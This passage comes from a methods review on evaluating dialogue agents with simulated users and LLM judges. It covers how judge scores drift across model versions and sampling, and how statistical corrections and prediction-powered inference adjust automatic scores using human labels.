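Rankings based on simulated users may match people's rankings more closely on narrower tasks. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that *SimulatorArena* found strong agreement between the two for maths tutoring and document writing.

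### Finding failures and comparing versions

A simulated user can expose a real fault even if it behaves unlike a typical user. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong order after a clear request, the developer can see the mistake in the transcript and fix it. Naous and colleagues recommend simulation for finding flaws at scale, and Hathidara and colleagues point out that it allows stress tests that would be infeasible with people. Someone still has to check the failures, since Seshadri and colleagues attributed 40% of the failures they read to the simulated user alone.

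Simulators are also well suited to comparing two versions of the same agent. The versions probably respond to an overly helpful simulated customer in similar ways, so much of the inflation in their scores should cancel when we subtract one from the other. It won't cancel if the change affects something the simulator rarely tests. For example, a version that handles vague requests better may show no improvement with a customer who is never vague. None of these studies had people test two versions of one agent, so the size of the remaining error is unknown.

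Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Researchers would report whether the ranking of the agents stayed the same. With nine agents and 20 tasks each, this would take 180 conversations with people, though a set this small could confirm only large differences between agents.

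## How can automatic scores be made repeatable and checked against people?

Simulated users and judge models make an evaluation easy to rerun, but the second run may give a different score even if the system under test is the same, because the judge, its settings or the software around it has changed. A score that stays the same can still be wrong, so developers also have to compare it with human labels.

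### Why scores change when the system hasn't

Switching to a new version of the judge can shift scores a lot. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 commercially hosted models score student essays, including 977 Brazilian ones on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In all five cases where a newer model replaced an older one from the same company, the average score shifted, by up to 133 points. Sunkavalli also lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, before it could score the English essays.

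In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested open-weight judges, which anyone can download and keep. They had successive versions score the same research proposals, then checked how much of the top 30% changed. Some of that group would change even if the same version scored the proposals twice, so the last column gives the extra change due to the new version.

| Replacement | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Top 30% that changed | Extra change due to the new version |
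|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote different comments on each one. This was the worst problem, and the average does not show it. When the same model judged computer code, its scores did not cluster at one value in this way. Neither study used conversations, so the effect could be larger or smaller in dialogue.

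Random sampling also changes verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict for that pair. The study deliberately used answers of similar quality and varied their order between runs, both of which would raise this figure. On MT-bench, the most consistent of the three judges in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

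Models seem to score more consistently when asked narrower questions. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models scored conversations on one criterion at a time, and repeated runs agreed closely even at temperature 1, with kappas between 0.89 and 0.97.

A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, when it should always choose the most likely word. Yagubyan's two judges changed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts, and *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found changes of up to 5.7%. This is partly because servers process requests in batches, and the software may do the calculation differently depending on the batch.

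When Yagubyan rewrote the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

Automatic scores for spoken dialogue also depend on transcription and speech-detection software. When Soltani and Boulianne repeated a test of how Freeze-Omni handles interruptions, its takeover rate was 30 points lower than in the original test. A newer version of the speech recogniser may explain part of the drop. Running both versions on the same saved audio would isolate the recogniser's effect.

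### Remedies and their price

| Cause | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates or withdraws the judge | Use an open-weight judge and keep a copy | Hardware, and perhaps less accuracy than the best commercial models |
| Random sampling | Run the judge several times and use the majority verdict | Fees rise with every run |
| Variation at temperature zero | Store every verdict | Storage, and privacy safeguards if real users took part |
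| Prompt wording | Publish the exact prompt and test other wordings | Extra runs, and a less tidy result |
| Transcription and speech detection | Release the code with version numbers, and keep the audio | Large files, and recordings that can identify people |

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) apply several of these remedies to a benchmark for assistants that look up information with online tools. They use an open-weight model, gpt-oss, as the judge, give it the same prompts for every system, and release their code and saved scores. The judge agreed with people fairly well on whether the assistant had met a request (kappa 0.68), but less well on the quality of the conversation (0.53). Because gpt-oss is also one of the nine systems tested, its own scores need extra caution.

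Another team can check the calculations from stored verdicts, but needs a new run to see whether the verdicts repeat. Repeated runs can be expensive. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 runs per comparison for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50 runs. Repeated runs also can't correct a consistent error. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that polling the same judge several times adds little when it tends to repeat its mistakes.

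Before replacing a judge, developers can have the old and new versions score the same fixed set of conversations. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 judge calls. If the new judge gives most items the same score, developers shouldn't use it. If it reorders the items more than rerunning the old judge would, they should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the overall level has moved, they can adjust the scores. The check set has to resemble the real material. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a check set of proposals but only 0.11 stricter on the other proposals.

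### Swapping the judge in *Enjoy Your Talk*

*Enjoy Your Talk* tests how dialogue scores change when a different model judges the same conversations. In the benchmark, 17 models talk with simulated users who have assigned personas, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescored 46 of them, covering 10 of the models. The table gives the changes in score on a scale from 0 to 100.

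| Quality | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −11.2 | −61.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | +31.0 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Fit with the user's persona | −13.2 | −36.8 (Seed 2.0 Mini) | None |
| Human-likeness | −12.0 | −36.4 (Seed 2.0 Pro) | +7.0 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | −1.8 | −8.3 (Seed 2.0 Pro) | None |

*Enjoy Your Talk* describes the change as a general offset that left the rankings intact, but supports this with only two examples and reports no rank correlation. The new judge lowered Gemma 4 31B's empathy score by 15.2 points and raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 14.8, whereas a general offset would have moved every model by a similar amount. These shifts would reverse the two models' order unless Gemma led by more than 30 points in the rescored conversations or was already behind. In the full benchmark, Gemma led by only 1.9 points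 on the same set of personas. Each model's figure comes from only about four conversations, so the test is too small to show what would happen to the full ranking.

Satisfaction with the outcome was much more stable, perhaps because it depends on a more concrete question, whether the user reached a stated goal. However, most models scored between 80 and 95 on it, which left less room for the judges to differ.

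The benchmark's rules require the simulated user, the judge and the system under test to come from different model families, to prevent bias towards models from the same family. In the main results, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the simulated user, the judge and one of the systems tested. When DeepSeek replaced it as the judge, both Gemini models in the test got higher empathy scores, so there is no sign that the Gemini judge favoured them. But DeepSeek scored the same conversations, so the test can't show whether a different simulated user would have led to different conversations.

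### Correcting a detector's errors

A small sample of human labels can show how far an automatic score is from the truth. Suppose a detector flags self-contradictions in 14% of a chatbot's replies. We need its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of replies without a contradiction that it correctly leaves unflagged. Then

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

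If a detector flags 14% of replies as containing a contradiction, and its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.95, the true rate is 0.09 / 0.75, or 12%. As a check, out of 1,000 replies the detector would flag 96 of the 120 that contain a contradiction and 44 of the 880 that don't, for a total of 140.

Suppose the 0.95 came from an older set of conversations, and specificity on the new ones is 0.90. The true rate is then 0.04 / 0.70, or 5.7%. A five-point drop in specificity halves the estimate because most replies contain no contradiction, so even a small increase in the false positive rate produces many false flags. Detectors often perform differently on unfamiliar conversations, so researchers need to measure error rates on the conversations they are scoring.

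Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. They also calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

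Here p is the flagged rate among n replies, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. People labelled m₁ replies as containing a contradiction and m₀ as not containing one. Scoring more replies shrinks only the first term, so it can't make up for having too few human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the detector to improve them. People label a random sample of replies, the detector scores every reply, and

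estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (detector's rate in the rest − detector's rate in sample)

The weight λ sets how much the detector can move the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, sets it to the value that gives the narrowest interval.

Suppose people label 250 replies and find contradictions in 30 of them (12%). The detector flags 35 of the same 250 (14%), of which 24 are real contradictions and 11 are false alarms. It then flags 16% of the other 2,500 replies, which suggests that the labeled sample happened to contain slightly fewer contradictions than usual. With λ at 0.6, the estimate rises to 12 + 0.6 × (16 − 14), or 13.2%.

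If the detector had flagged 14% of the other replies too, every method would give 12%, but with different 95% intervals.

| Method | Interval around 12% |
|---|---|
| The 250 human labels alone | ±4.0 points |
| Correction formula | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.6 | ±3.0 points |

Here the correction formula gives a wider interval than the human labels would alone, because it uses them only to estimate the detector's error rates and not to estimate directly how common contradictions are. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven real judges on human votes between chatbot answers. All seven were too inaccurate for the corrected score to beat the same number of human labels. Their condition for beating human labels is hardest to meet for rare behaviours. Even if sensitivity and specificity are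 both 0.95, human labels alone are better when the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 6% of replies.

Prediction-powered inference needs fewer human labels when the detector agrees more closely with people. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), it reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the detector and people. In the example this correlation is 0.70, so a study needs about half as many labels, provided there are plenty of unlabelled replies. The judge in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.69, would reduce the number by between 35% and 48%. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by only 9%, which may not be worth the effort. The formulas also become less reliable with fewer than 20 labels.

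Both methods depend on how researchers choose the replies to label. Lee and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference gives biased results if contradictions are more common in the labelled sample than in the rest. The correction formula still works in this case, but only if the detector's error rates are the same in both. A random sample of the conversations under evaluation avoids both problems. Labelling only the suspicious cases, or deciding what to label next from earlier results, would break the assumptions of most of these methods, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that allow for it.

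### Separate labels for each system

A judge's error rates measured on one system may not apply to another. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the differences estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
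|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake worse. The judge was much less accurate on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this number, so a small value greatly magnifies any error. No statistical method could fully correct for a judge this inaccurate. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the difference between them, and its interval excludes the true value.

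Fiedler recommends reporting whether scores are corrected, how many labels each system has, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. Software can do some of this work. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for evaluations with small samples.

### A worked comparison of two assistants

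Suppose a travel company wants to know whether version B of its booking assistant contradicts itself less often than version A. It could proceed as follows.

1. Define the behaviour before looking at any results. Here the measure is the share of conversations in which the assistant contradicts itself at least once. Counting conversations instead of replies avoids treating several replies from one conversation as independent evidence.
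2. Fix the inputs. Both versions attempt the same 1,000 booking tasks with the same open-weight simulated user, prompt and maximum length. For a stricter comparison, the company could copy Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), who in *TURNWISE* gave every system the same earlier turns and compared only the final replies. Neither version would then have to deal with its own earlier mistakes, so this should be an additional test.
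3. Store the transcripts, the detector's verdicts, the prompts and the software versions. The same version of the detector has to score every conversation.
4. Choose 200 tasks at random and have people label both versions' conversations on them. The annotators shouldn't know which version they are reading or what the detector decided. In a pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk*, annotators could see the judge's scores, which may have drawn their own ratings towards them.
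5. Correct each version's rate using its own labels.
6. Calculate intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the data and recalculating the difference, keeping the two versions' conversations on each task together.

Random variation in the detector's verdicts doesn't invalidate the corrected rate, because it affects the labelled and unlabelled conversations alike. It only widens the interval, so the company can decide whether a narrower one is worth the fees for repeated runs. If annotators worked at the speed and pay in ABC-Eval, labelling the 400 conversations once would cost about $2,000, and probably less for a single behaviour.

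Here is a possible result, again with λ at 0.6.

| Conversations with a contradiction | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, all 1,000 | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| Detector, the 200 labelled | 20% | 14% |
| People, the 200 labelled | 18% | 16% |
| Detector, the other 800 | 20% | 15% |
| Corrected rate | 18.0% | 16.6% |

Based on the detector alone, version B appears to be better by 5.2 points, with an interval of about ±3.3. After correction, the difference is only 1.4 points, with an interval of about ±6 if we treat the two versions' conversations as unrelated. In the labelled sample, the detector flagged 12 more conversations for version A than for version B, but people found a contradiction in only 4 more. The detector's errors produced the other 8. It wrongly flagged 11 conversations for version A and 6 for version B, and it missed contradictions in 7 conversations for version A and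 10 for version B.

Even if people labelled all 2,000 conversations, the interval would still be about ±3.3 points, so the company would need more tasks to confirm such a small difference.

The company should also run a small user study, because these figures can't show whether customers prefer version B or whether it has a new fault that nobody thought to define. It could ask 60 customers to plan a trip of their own with both versions, in random order, and choose the one they prefer. At least 39 would have to choose the same version for the preference to be significant at the 5% level. Annotators could then label some of these conversations for contradictions, to check whether the detector's error rates are similar with real users.
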